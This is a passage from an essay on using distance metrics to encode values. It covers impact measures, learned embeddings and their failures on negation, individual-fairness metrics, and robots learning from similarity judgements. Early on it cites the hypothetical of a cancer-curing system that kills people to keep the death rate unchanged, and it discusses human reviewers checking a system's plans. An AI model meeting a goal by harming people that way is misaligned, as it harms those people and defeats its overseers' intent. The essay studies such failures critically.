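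The problem is worse when the metric limits what a system may do. A metric measures the size of a change, not whether it is good or bad. If a cure raises a patient's utility by 0.8, any metric that protects the patient with L = 1 must therefore put the cure at least 0.8 away from the present. A rule against moving the world by 0.8 or more then forbids the cure along with harms of the same size. The Arbital essay explains that a system told to cure cancer while keeping the world close to how it would have been had the system done nothing might kill enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged.

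Exempting the consequences of success doesn't fix this. If the task is to paint all cars pink, we want people to notice the colour, but we don't want the paint to be made of tiny machines that copy themselves. The noticing and the copying are both consequences of painting the cars, and the obvious way to tell them apart is to know which one people would welcome.

The designer also cannot count on finding a safe setting for μ by trial. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting with μ so high that the system does nothing, then gradually lowering it. A million steps might change nothing, and the next might take the system past useful behaviour into danger. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the system had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI. They prefer to exempt particular effects, such as the content of a message the system sends, but admit that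 the message could then be dangerous.

A more modest use of an over-inclusive metric is to decide which parts of a plan people should review before it goes ahead. The Arbital essay proposes this as a fallback, with the largest changes listed first. An over-inclusive metric then uses up reviewers' attention. In an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, published with *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. Together they can check 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th. In the same exchange, Christiano supposes that 1% of big changes turn out to be important. If a plan makes 1,000 big changes and the metric doesn't help rank them further, a day's checks will catch between four and five of the ten important ones on average.

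Christiano would therefore train the system to predict which changes people would call a problem, using the size of a change as one clue. If the system can learn what a big change is, this should work at least as well as assuming that every big change has a 1% chance of mattering, and it could work much better because the system could also learn what people object to. Yudkowsky worries that the system would learn a rule nobody fully understands, and that this rule could fail when a more capable version of the system considers plans unlike any in its training.

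## Whose priorities does a learned metric carry?

A developer can train a model on examples and use the resulting distances as a ground metric, without writing a formula. The developer may never think about which differences between outcomes matter, but the distances still depend on the training data and on the objective, the quantity that training optimizes.

### How training produces distances

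An embedding model is a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The distance between two inputs can be defined as the straight-line distance between their lists, d(x,y) = |f(x) − f(y)|. d obeys the triangle inequality, but two different inputs may get the same list, so in general it is only a pseudometric.

Many developers instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when drawn as arrows from the origin. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One minus the cosine is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For arrows at 0°, 45° and 90°, it is 0.29 between adjacent arrows but 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. If we first scale every arrow to length 1, the straight-line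 distance between their tips is √(2 − 2 × cosine), which obeys the triangle inequality and ranks pairs in the same order as one minus the cosine.

A common kind of training gives the model an input x, a partner that should end up close to it, and other inputs that should end up further away. The objective is to raise

p = e^s(x, partner) ÷ the sum of e^s(x, z) over the partner and all the other inputs z,

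where s is the similarity between two embeddings. If there is one partner and one other input, both with a similarity of 0.5 to x, then p is 0.5. Pulling the partner in to 0.9 and pushing the other input out to 0.1 raises p to 0.69. Training repeats small adjustments of this kind over a great many examples. The objective contains no information about what any input is worth to anyone, only about which inputs are partners. For CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, the partner of each image is its caption.

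Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise objects in any light. Each photograph's partner is the same photograph with its colours changed at random, and the other inputs are different photographs, also recoloured at random. A number in the embedding that tracks colour makes partners less similar, which lowers p. It also doesn't help distinguish partners from other photographs, because all the colours are random. Training therefore shrinks that number. If training succeeds completely, a photograph and its recoloured version get the same embedding, so the distance between them is zero.

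In the bedroom example, this seems to suit someone who barely minds new paint. But the same training also sets the distance between a healthy sleeper and one whose lips have turned blue from lack of oxygen to zero, so no finite L works for anyone who cares about the sleeper.

### Categories from another task

An older example shows how a metric can inherit priorities from a task that has little to do with its later use. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied Fréchet Inception Distance, then the main score for ranking image generators. The score represents each image by an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers taken from a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It approximates the embeddings of the real images by one Gaussian distribution and those of the generated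 images by another, then computes a version of the Wasserstein distance between the two. The ground metric is the straight-line distance between embeddings, and a lower score is better.

ImageNet has several categories for cats but none for people or faces. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied the score to generated portraits, it was most sensitive to areas outside the face, which often contained objects that ImageNet does categorize, such as seat belts and bow ties.

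They then generated 250,000 portraits and, without altering any of them, picked a sample of 50,000 whose embeddings better matched those of real photographs. The score fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. They could find no clear visual improvement, though one of that size should be obvious. When they computed the same kind of score from CLIP's embeddings, it fell by only 4%.

The problem also arose without deliberate selection. One image generator, trained using an ImageNet network, scored about as well as a rival but produced more distorted faces. Presumably nobody had decided that seat belts matter more than faces in a portrait. People chose ImageNet's categories for a different task, and others reused the distances.

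### The same predictions with different distances

Training may leave the distances undetermined even when the data and the task are fixed. Suppose a film service describes each film by two numbers, one for humour and one for gentleness. A gentle comedy is (1, 1) and a violent comedy is (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. The service also gives each viewer two numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a viewer with (3, 2), it predicts 3 + 2 = 5 for the gentle comedy and 3 − 2 = 1 for the violent one. For a viewer with (3, −2), it predicts 1 and 5.

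Now divide every film's second number by ten and multiply every viewer's second number by ten. The films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the first viewer becomes (3, 20), and the predicted ratings are still 5 and 1. But the cosine similarity of the two films is now

(1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 0.98.

If we multiply the films' second numbers by ten instead, and divide the viewers' by ten, the similarity is −0.98. Replacing ten with s gives a similarity of (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which can be anything strictly between −1 and 1. A parent therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the two comedies are nearly identical or nearly opposite.

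Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the outcome depends on the form of the penalty that developers usually add to the objective to keep the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies to the product of the model's two tables of numbers, rescaling doesn't change it, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. When each embedding has as many numbers as there are films, one of these solutions gives every pair of different films a cosine similarity of 0, which makes all films equally far apart, as under the discrete metric.

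If the penalty instead applies separately to the viewers' numbers and the films' numbers, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change any cosine. For the two viewers and two films above, Steck and colleagues' formula gives a similarity of 1/(5 − λ), where λ, the strength of the penalty, lies between 0 and 4. The similarity is close to 0.2 for a very weak penalty, 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 3. A developer who tunes λ to predict ratings well also changes the measured similarity of the two comedies, probably without intending to.

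They tested this on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three rescalings of one solution produced very different patterns of similarity between items, although the model's predictions stayed the same. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers can have different penalties.

One of their remedies is to compare predicted ratings instead of embeddings. The two viewers' ratings are (5, 1) for the gentle comedy and (1, 5) for the violent one, so the similarity is 10/26, or about 0.38, however we rescale the embeddings. But the similarity now depends on who the viewers are. With 99 viewers like the first and one like the second, it rises to 0.90, even though every viewer rates the two films four points apart.

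### What stays the same after retraining

*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more general form of this problem. It studies models that generate data by passing a list of numbers, called a latent code, through a function called a decoder. Two such models can generate exactly the same images, with the same frequencies, from quite different codes. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all models that produce the same distribution of data.

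Syrota and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest path between two codes is identifiable when it is measured by adding up the small changes in the decoded image along the path. Two models that generate the same images may label them with different codes, but the paths through the images are the same, so the shortest one has the same length. The proof assumes, among other things, that the decoder never turns two different codes into the same image. The straight-line distance between two codes is not identifiable, except in special cases where the generated data form a flat surface.

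To test this, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. They did this for handwritten digits and for photographs of celebrities' faces. In both cases, the path distances varied less from model to model than the straight-line distances did, even though the face model might violate the assumption about codes.

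However, adding up small changes in the images requires a metric on images, usually the straight-line distance between their pixel values. If a series of realistic images leads from the sleeper to the dead person in the same posture, and only a few pixels change along the way, the path is short, and it will be short in every retrained model. But the discrete metric is identifiable too, as Syrota and colleagues point out, so agreement between models is no evidence that a distance is useful.

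They accept that the choice of data metric directly affects the result, but argue that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice much easier. They rightly add that stating how one compares data makes an analysis more transparent. Units help less when a record contains several kinds of measurement, such as temperature and pain, because someone still has to weigh one against the other.

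### A statement and its negation

Researchers have also measured how much weight existing models give to the difference between a statement and its negation, which people usually care about. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that text models learn what words mean from the words around them, which makes them insensitive to negation and to opposites. "Hot" and "cold", for example, appear in much the same sentences.

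*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between the medical phrases "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" in three embedding models.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test. It compared an original sentence with a paraphrase that people had rated as very similar and with a simple negation of the original. Eight general-purpose models rated the paraphrase as closer 77% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test with three options, which combined negations with opposites, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

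Despite such failures, the embeddings do contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The similarity score reflects little of this shift. Cao gave more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best distinguished paraphrases from negations, which raised average accuracy on the first test from 77% to 82%. On the harder test, weights learned from 1,000 of its examples raised accuracy from 59% to 75%.

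The new weights also lowered the average correlation between the models' similarities and human similarity ratings, from 0.866 to 0.857 on the first test's data. The loss is small, but it shows that the two aims can conflict. Cao explains that the ratings mainly reflect whether two sentences are about the same topic. A librarian looking for everything about a drug might prefer the original weights, and a nurse checking whether to give it would probably prefer the new ones. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) reports a similar conflict in search, where extra training on negation could make general search worse. Most of the search models it tested still failed to account for negation, though some newer ones did much better.

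In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software meant to detect when an edit changed an instruction's meaning. It raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the old and new versions fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness. The two versions had a similarity of 0.96, or a distance of 0.28 by the formula above. At least one harmless rewording had a similarity of only 0.87, or a distance of 0.51, almost twice that of the dangerous reversal.

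But Frias also found a flaw in the obvious test of embeddings. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and paraphrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full paraphrases about 6%. A test built from such examples doesn't show whether a model responds to meaning or to wording. In 13 of 18 comparisons of this kind, every reversal scored closer to the original than any paraphrase.

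Frias therefore wrote paraphrases and reversals that shared similar numbers of words with the original. The two strongest models then gave a randomly chosen paraphrase a higher similarity than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The model in the audited software remained at about chance. Each task had only ten pairs of each type, and only one person labelled them, but the results are still good evidence against the claim that embeddings can't represent negation at all. However, the best threshold changed with the amount of shared wording, so no single threshold worked well even for the strong models.

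Models that compare images with text have a more severe problem. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested them on about 79,000 examples. In one task, the model had to choose the right caption for a photograph from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption said what was present, but 3% of the time when the correct caption said what was absent. It did worse than guessing because it often chose captions that said something in the picture was absent. For example, "This image does not include a cat" is false for a photograph of a cat, but it mentions the right animal.

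Making the model about seven times larger didn't help with negation. Two models made for medical images lost 16 and 33 percentage points of accuracy on chest X-rays when the question involved negation. Retraining CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negations raised recall on searches with negations by 10%.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem largely to the captions CLIP learned from. People rarely caption a photograph "a dog not on the grass". But what people bother to write under pictures is a poor guide to what they care about. Few people would caption a photograph of a building site "no safety barriers", though a safety inspector might search for that.

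### Fitting distances to human judgements

If distances learned from other tasks reflect the wrong priorities, developers can ask people directly which things are alike. The most thorough attempt is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). It starts from an existing collection of judgements in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out, implying that the other two were the most similar pair.

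They first trained a "teacher" by adjusting an existing model's embeddings to predict these choices. Each embedding x became Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If the similarities of the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a probability of e² ÷ (e² + e + 1), or 67%, that people choose the first pair. Training changed W and b to bring such probabilities closer to estimates based on people's answers, including how uncertain those answers were. W plays a similar role to the weights on gender and height in the causal models discussed earlier, but here the participants' choices determine it. The teacher then labelled a large set of new picture triples, which the team used to retrain other models.

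In a new test with 473 participants, the original models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time on triples from broadly different categories, and the retrained models matched it 66% to 69% of the time. A single participant matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. In one original model, pictures of lizards were close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizard pictures were closer to those of other animals. The retrained models were also better at classifying pictures from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons.

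So people's judgements can replace the priorities of an earlier task, at least in part. But the participants judged which objects are alike, not how much they valued each one. A person may group a lizard with a dog because both are animals and still care far more about the dog. The results also favour common ways of grouping things. If most people group by kind and a few group by colour, a model that follows the majority scores well but is no use to the few. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models do not account for context.

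Some research on text deals with values more directly. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found that embeddings of survey questions reproduce much of the pattern in people's answers. Questions about tolerance and about protecting nature are close together, and both are far from questions about power. These distances show which values tend to go together, but not which ones a particular person holds. Embeddings can also mix up different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), the direction from immoral to moral in an OpenAI embedding model correlated at 0.58 with the direction from ungrammatical to grammatical.

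Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected human ratings of how similar actions were to one another and of the same actions on morality and other values. A learning program received a fixed table of similarities, from people or from a language model, and repeatedly chose one of ten actions. After each choice, it received a reward based on the human value ratings. Programs with more human-like similarities learned the values faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning.

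This is good evidence that similarity judgements help a program learn values, but the values themselves came from the rewards. The formula that Wynn and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis makes the division clear. Suppose the program knows the scores of two actions, whose similarity to each other is 0.5, and must predict the score of a third, whose similarity to each of them is 0.6. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is

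0.6 × (first score + second score) ÷ (1 + 0.5).

If theft scores −2 and fraud −1, the program predicts −1.2 for blackmail. If someone with the opposite values scores theft at 2 and fraud at 1, the same similarities lead it to predict 1.2. Wynn and colleagues therefore describe human-like similarities as helpful but not sufficient.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared language models' internal distances with moral judgements. They sorted 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions into five virtues and the opposing vices, such as care and harm. For each of 23 models, they averaged the embeddings of the most typical actions in each category. If a model represents a virtue and its vice as opposites, the cosine similarity of the two averages should be negative. For care and harm, it was positive in 18 of the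 23 models and averaged 0.31. Purity and degradation were much better separated, with an average of −0.75.

They then trained four models in two ways on the same judgements. One method adjusted the models' internal similarities to match similarities computed from the moral judgements. The correlation between the two rose from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but the models became only slightly better, if at all, at choosing the right moral judgement. The other method trained the models to give the right judgement, which raised their accuracy to about 70–78% but barely changed the correlation. A model's answers about right and wrong and its internal distances are therefore weak evidence about each other.

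Even a perfect match with these target similarities would leave out part of what people value. Li and colleagues describe each action by ten numbers, one for each virtue and vice. A purely caring act has a positive number only for care, a purely loyal act only for loyalty, and a purely harmful act only for harm. If the three acts are equally typical of their kinds, the caring act is as far from the loyal one as from the harmful one, by either cosine similarity or straight-line distance.

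## Can people pass on their values by saying which cases are alike?

The people whose judgements shaped these learned metrics were mostly comparing pictures, sentences or everyday actions, not telling a machine what they value. A developer could ask for similar comparisons in order to teach a machine human values. In a forum discussion of impact measures, a commenter suggested that researchers might ask "how different are scenarios A and B?" and use the answers to train an ontology, a set of concepts for dividing up the world, instead of asking which scenario is better and training a utility function. The commenter hoped this would make other alignment problems easier, but doubted that it avoided the main obstacles to giving a machine human values.

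### How much the answers could reveal

Suppose the walker answers such questions exactly, and takes "how different" to mean how much the difference matters. As shown earlier, the answers determine the walker's utilities up to their sign and an added constant. If the walker also mentions preferring free hands to getting wet, that determines the sign. Any preference between two outcomes of unequal utility would determine it.

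The questions needn't cover every pair. If we take two outcomes that are some distance apart and place them on a line, their distances to any other outcome fix its position. With 20 outcomes, that takes 1 + 2 × 18 = 37 answers about difference. One preference then settles the ranking of all 190 pairs, as well as the sizes of the gaps.

Real people won't give such answers. They find it easier to say which of two things is more like a third than to give a number, but these comparisons reveal less. Someone with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for free hands, umbrella and wet would answer every comparison the same way as someone with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, because both place the umbrella between the other two outcomes and nearer to free hands. Yet the first person should take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%, and the second if it is above 10%. Comparisons with more outcomes would narrow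 the range of possible utilities.

A person may also have several concerns that don't fit on one scale. The distances then come from a set of utility functions, and one preference no longer determines them all. People may report how alike two outcomes look instead of how much the difference matters to them, and their answers can change depending on what else they are comparing. Researchers in fair classification have worked on these difficulties since 2011, because they need distances between people that reflect ethical judgements.

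### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, discuss an advertising network that sorted visitors to websites into 66 groups, which a bank then used to decide which credit card to offer them. To prevent discrimination in such systems, they proposed that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar treatment. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible decisions, and it must satisfy

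D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x,y)

for every two people x and y. Here d is the distance between the people, and D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation.

For a yes-or-no decision, total variation is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If p(x) is the chance for person x, the rule requires |p(x) − p(y)| to be at most d(x,y). A metric permits a utility function under the same condition, with outcomes in place of people and utilities in place of chances. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example of two college applicants with nearly the same records but different family wealth. If the metric ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart, an algorithm that gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7 breaks the rule.

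Accepting a metric commits a person to nothing until someone limits L and fixes a scale. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1, and probabilities already have a scale, so a distance of 0.1 between two people means their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points.

However, the rule doesn't determine who should get the yes. If p satisfies it, so does 1 − p, which gives the strongest applicants the worst chances. Dwork and colleagues leave this open deliberately, so that an advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with poor credit can use the same metric. They expect someone outside the company, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to supply the metric and so decide which differences between people may count. The company then picks whichever classifier suits it best within those limits, including the direction in which the differences count.

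The rule also limits how differently a classifier can treat two groups. If the metric never exceeds 1, then by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality the largest gap the rule allows between their acceptance rates is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues show that the rule guarantees roughly equal rates exactly when this distance is small. If the groups differ a lot under the metric, the rule allows a large gap.

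Some ordinary policies fail the test. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's objection that a principle of this kind forbids sharp cut-offs, such as a minimum driving age. Two people born a day apart are very similar, but for one day only the older one may drive. The cut-off fails for the same reason as the lethal dose, where a sudden jump in utility left no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Asking an arbiter

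Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining the metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, suggests getting it from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task and can recognise similar cases without having to explain why. The arbiter answers easy questions about whether person a is closer to b or to c, and hard questions about the numerical distance between two people.

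The method starts from one representative person, r, and uses the easy answers to sort everyone else by distance from r. For 1,000 people, a standard sorting procedure needs at most about 9,000 of these answers. The arbiter then gives numerical distances from r for the first and last people in the list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance α, the method splits the list in half and repeats this on each half. When they differ by α or less, everyone in that part of the list gets the same distance. The number of hard questions grows only with 1/α or the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger. Asking for the distance between every pair of 1,000 people would take 499,500 questions.

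The method estimates the distance between any two people x and y as |d(r,x) − d(r,y)|. By the triangle inequality, apart from the tolerance, this estimate is never more than the true distance. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimate is 0.2. If x and y are both 0.3 from r, the estimate is 0, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest of their estimates, just as d_U takes the largest gap over a set of functions.

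Underestimating distances is safe for fair treatment, because it only makes the rule stricter, but under the Wasserstein guarantee it leaves people unprotected. A metric that is safe for fair treatment could therefore be dangerous if someone reused it to judge models. In the bedroom example, it might put the sleeper and the dead person at distance zero.

Ilvento assumes a single arbiter, or several who all agree, with stable and consistent opinions. A relaxed version lets the arbiter give slightly wrong numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes in the easy ones. They assume that an expert's chance of picking the closer of two people depends on the gap between the squared distances. If the squared distances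 are 1 and 2, the expert is right 73% of the time, and if they are 2 and 4, 88% of the time. They also assume that the true metric is a straight-line distance between weighted combinations of people's features. Under these and other, more technical assumptions, they prove that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows.

This is a clever way to get a scale from comparisons alone, but the scale depends on how often the experts make mistakes. Suppose two experts have the same opinions about who is alike, but one is tired and makes more errors. The method will produce larger distances from the alert expert's answers, and larger distances allow larger differences in treatment. An expert's error rate doesn't seem a good reason to give two patients more or less similar care.

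### Judging defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a metric from people's judgments. They recruited 29 Americans who reported having served on a jury, and kept the answers of 20 after removing those who failed attention checks or finished too quickly. All participants judged the same 200 defendants from Florida, rating on a five-point scale how likely each was to commit another crime within two years and saying whether they would grant bail.

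Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from participants' ratings of defendants instead of asking them to compare defendants, because, they point out, ratings from past decisions are often easier to obtain than comparisons. Two of their three learning methods treated defendants as similar if they had the same rating and as different otherwise, so a rating of 1 was as different from 2 as from 5. The third also used the order of the ratings.

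Wang and colleagues trained the metrics on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting ratings, and clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's. They also tried one method on scores from COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges make bail decisions. Straight-line distance got between 31% and 40% of the comparisons wrong, depending on how the test was set up, and the best learned metric reduced this by 2 to 5 percentage points.

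The bail decisions are better evidence of participants' values. On average, participants granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. For defendants they considered likely to reoffend, individual rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. Two participants could therefore agree about which defendants are alike in risk but disagree about whether to grant them bail. A metric built from the risk ratings would leave out this disagreement, because the researchers had asked participants to rate risk. Even the bail decisions are imperfect evidence of values, since participants earned a bonus for each decision that matched what the defendant went on to do.

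*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) comes closer to asking people about their values. It uses their judgements about who deserves equal treatment as constraints on a model, without first building a metric.

### What the arbiter must already know

Fleisher raises four objections to treating the rule as a definition of fairness, and the most important here is that we have to decide what it is fair to consider before we can say which people are relevantly alike. Fleisher imagines a university whose algorithm learns from past admissions to prefer white applicants, because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a white applicant with 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250.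 Each university can write down a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. We need a moral judgement about when race may count to distinguish the two policies, and we can't get that judgement from the idea of similarity. Philosophers have long made this complaint about Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, and call it the problem of emptiness.

The objection is weaker against the idea of passing on values through distances. A definition is circular if it presupposes what it defines, but values can only be passed on by someone who already has them. The arbiter expresses moral judgements in the distances, and the classifier gets them from there. Fleisher considers a similar reply, that the metric usefully collects people's prior judgements, and finds it promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. Another reply is that the rule brings our principles and our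 judgements of particular cases into agreement. Fleisher answers that this might justify believing the rule but wouldn't make it a definition.

The arbiter's moral judgement may be bad. Averaging over many arbiters removes random errors but not a bias they share. If every arbiter puts black and white applicants with equally good records 0.1 too far apart, the average will too, and the rule will allow an unjustified gap of ten percentage points in their chances. Ilvento asks for an arbiter without explicit biases, but Fleisher points to psychological evidence that people also have biases they don't know about. The best defence Fleisher offers is to also check group statistics such as acceptance rates, where a shared bias may be visible. Dwork and colleagues had already explored combining the rule with such checks.

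Fleisher also argues that some tasks have no accurate metric because the values involved have no common measure. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, which improves her application, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from Alice, the ideal applicant, then their distances from her must be equal both before and after the retake. But the retake brought Claire closer to Alice and left Bridget's distance unchanged, so the distances can't be equal both times.

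The argument depends on treating indecision as equality. Suppose the committee instead keeps two utility functions, one for achievement and one for community, with the following made-up values.

| Applicant | Achievement | Community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridget | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claire, SAT 1300 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Claire, SAT 1320 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Both functions rate Claire higher after the retake, but they rank Claire and Bridget differently, so the committee remains undecided. The metric d_U still exists, and it puts Bridget 0.20 from Claire before the retake and 0.22 after it, with Claire's two applications 0.02 apart. The committee must decide how large a gap in achievement matters as much as a given gap in community, and Fleisher could fairly object that this is the same problem. But the committee needs only upper limits on the gaps, not a single score for each applicant.

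### Passing the test while treating people badly

Finally, Fleisher objects that a system can satisfy the rule and still be unfair. A college that rejects everyone treats similar people similarly, and so does a court system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher argues that the rejected applicants would be right to call their treatment unfair, even though a defender of the rule could call both cases wrongs of some other kind. Fleisher adds that a notion of fairness that allows such decisions is not much use for making algorithms ethical. No choice of metric prevents either case, because a constant function satisfies every Lipschitz condition and adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

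In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) notes that these examples need not disadvantage any particular group, but proves that other manipulations can. Suppose a set of scores satisfies the rule, and someone lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and every higher score by 0.1. No two scores are further apart than before, so the new scores also satisfy the rule. If 60 of the 100 members of one group scored 0.5, 20 scored higher, and the rest scored 0.4 or below, the group's average falls by 0.08. The average falls by only 0.04 in another group of 100 where 20 members scored 0.5, 20 scored higher, and the rest scored 0.4 or below.

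Räz also describes a manipulation that reorders scores. It turns 0.6 into 0.4, leaves 0.5 unchanged, reverses the order of the scores in between, and lowers everything above 0.6 by 0.2. Again, no gap between scores grows, but an applicant who scored 0.6 now ranks below one who scored 0.5. A company could use this to hire the weaker members of a group and later cite their performance as a reason to discriminate.

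These manipulations work only if the targeted group has more of its members in the affected range than other groups do, and they lower other people's scores too. Comparing the groups' average scores could expose the manipulations, and checking the order of the scores could expose the one that reverses it.

The choice of metric can also make the rule empty. Räz considers a record that contains something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, and uses the discrete metric, which puts any two different people at distance 1. Since their chances can't differ by more than 1, every way of treating them satisfies the rule. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) criticises individual fairness for not truly treating people as individuals. Räz's example does recognise everyone as an individual, but the rule then doesn't forbid any treatment.

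Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a notion of individual fairness should rest on comparisons, that finite evidence should be enough to prove any violation, and that unfairness should have a direction, for example one given by an order on the possible decisions. Dwork and colleagues' rule compares people, and one pair is enough to prove a violation, but it has no direction. If two similar applicants have admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the rule shows only that the gap is too large. If we add that admission is better than rejection, we can also say that the applicant with 0.7 has the complaint.

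An order on decisions still gives less information than the single preference that fixed the walker's utilities. Everyone may agree that applicants are better off admitted but disagree about which ones to admit. Olson and colleagues mention an approach that addresses this disagreement directly, in which arbiters judge whether one person deserves better treatment than another.

### Robots that ask about similarity first

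Roboticists have tried asking people about similarity and, separately, about preferences. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that carries coffee to a table. Some days its owner wants the mug kept away from a laptop in case of spills, and other days close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays clear. These preferences are opposite, but distance from the laptop matters in both cases. A metric can't be used to tell a utility function from its reverse, which is an advantage here because the robot can learn one set of distances and use it on both kinds of day.

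In their method, a person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. The method trains an embedding to put those two closer to each other than to the third. The person then compares many pairs of movements and says which one they prefer in each, and the robot uses the embedding to learn a reward function from these preferences.

In simulation, a program that knew the four relevant features answered the similarity questions. The harder of two tests described each movement by 2,037 numbers. There, an embedding trained on 100 answers was of little use, but one trained on 1,000 led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives, including an embedding trained on the same number of preference questions.

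Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. An embedding trained on all their answers was twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features that mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop. An embedding trained without one person's answers also helped the robot learn that person's preferences. The effect was much smaller than in simulation, though. Bobu and colleagues had also told the participants about the two features in advance and assigned their preferences, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen.

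Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. Suppose movement P is low and far from the laptop, Q is as low as P but near the laptop, and R is as far from the laptop as P but high. Someone worried about the laptop will probably pair P with R. Bobu and colleagues wanted answers that don't depend on preferences, but concede that theirs may depend on them somewhat. Some dependence is useful for passing on values, because the robot can learn from it how much each feature matters. But an embedding trained on everyone's answers blends different people's priorities.

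*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) deliberately makes the ground metric depend on a person's preferences. Its method trains an embedding on rankings of three videos by similarity, where similarity reflects preferences. It then rewards the robot for behaviour close to demonstrations that the person likes. It measures closeness by finding the optimal transport plan between the frames of two videos, using the learned embedding to define the ground metric.

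The demonstrations show which outcomes are better, which the distances alone can't show. If the distances come from a single utility function and the demonstration is the best possible outcome, minus the distance from it equals the utility function, up to an added constant. For the walker, minus the distance from free hands gives 0, −5 and −10, which is correct. If the demonstration isn't the best outcome, the robot loses as much reward for improving on it as for doing worse by the same amount.

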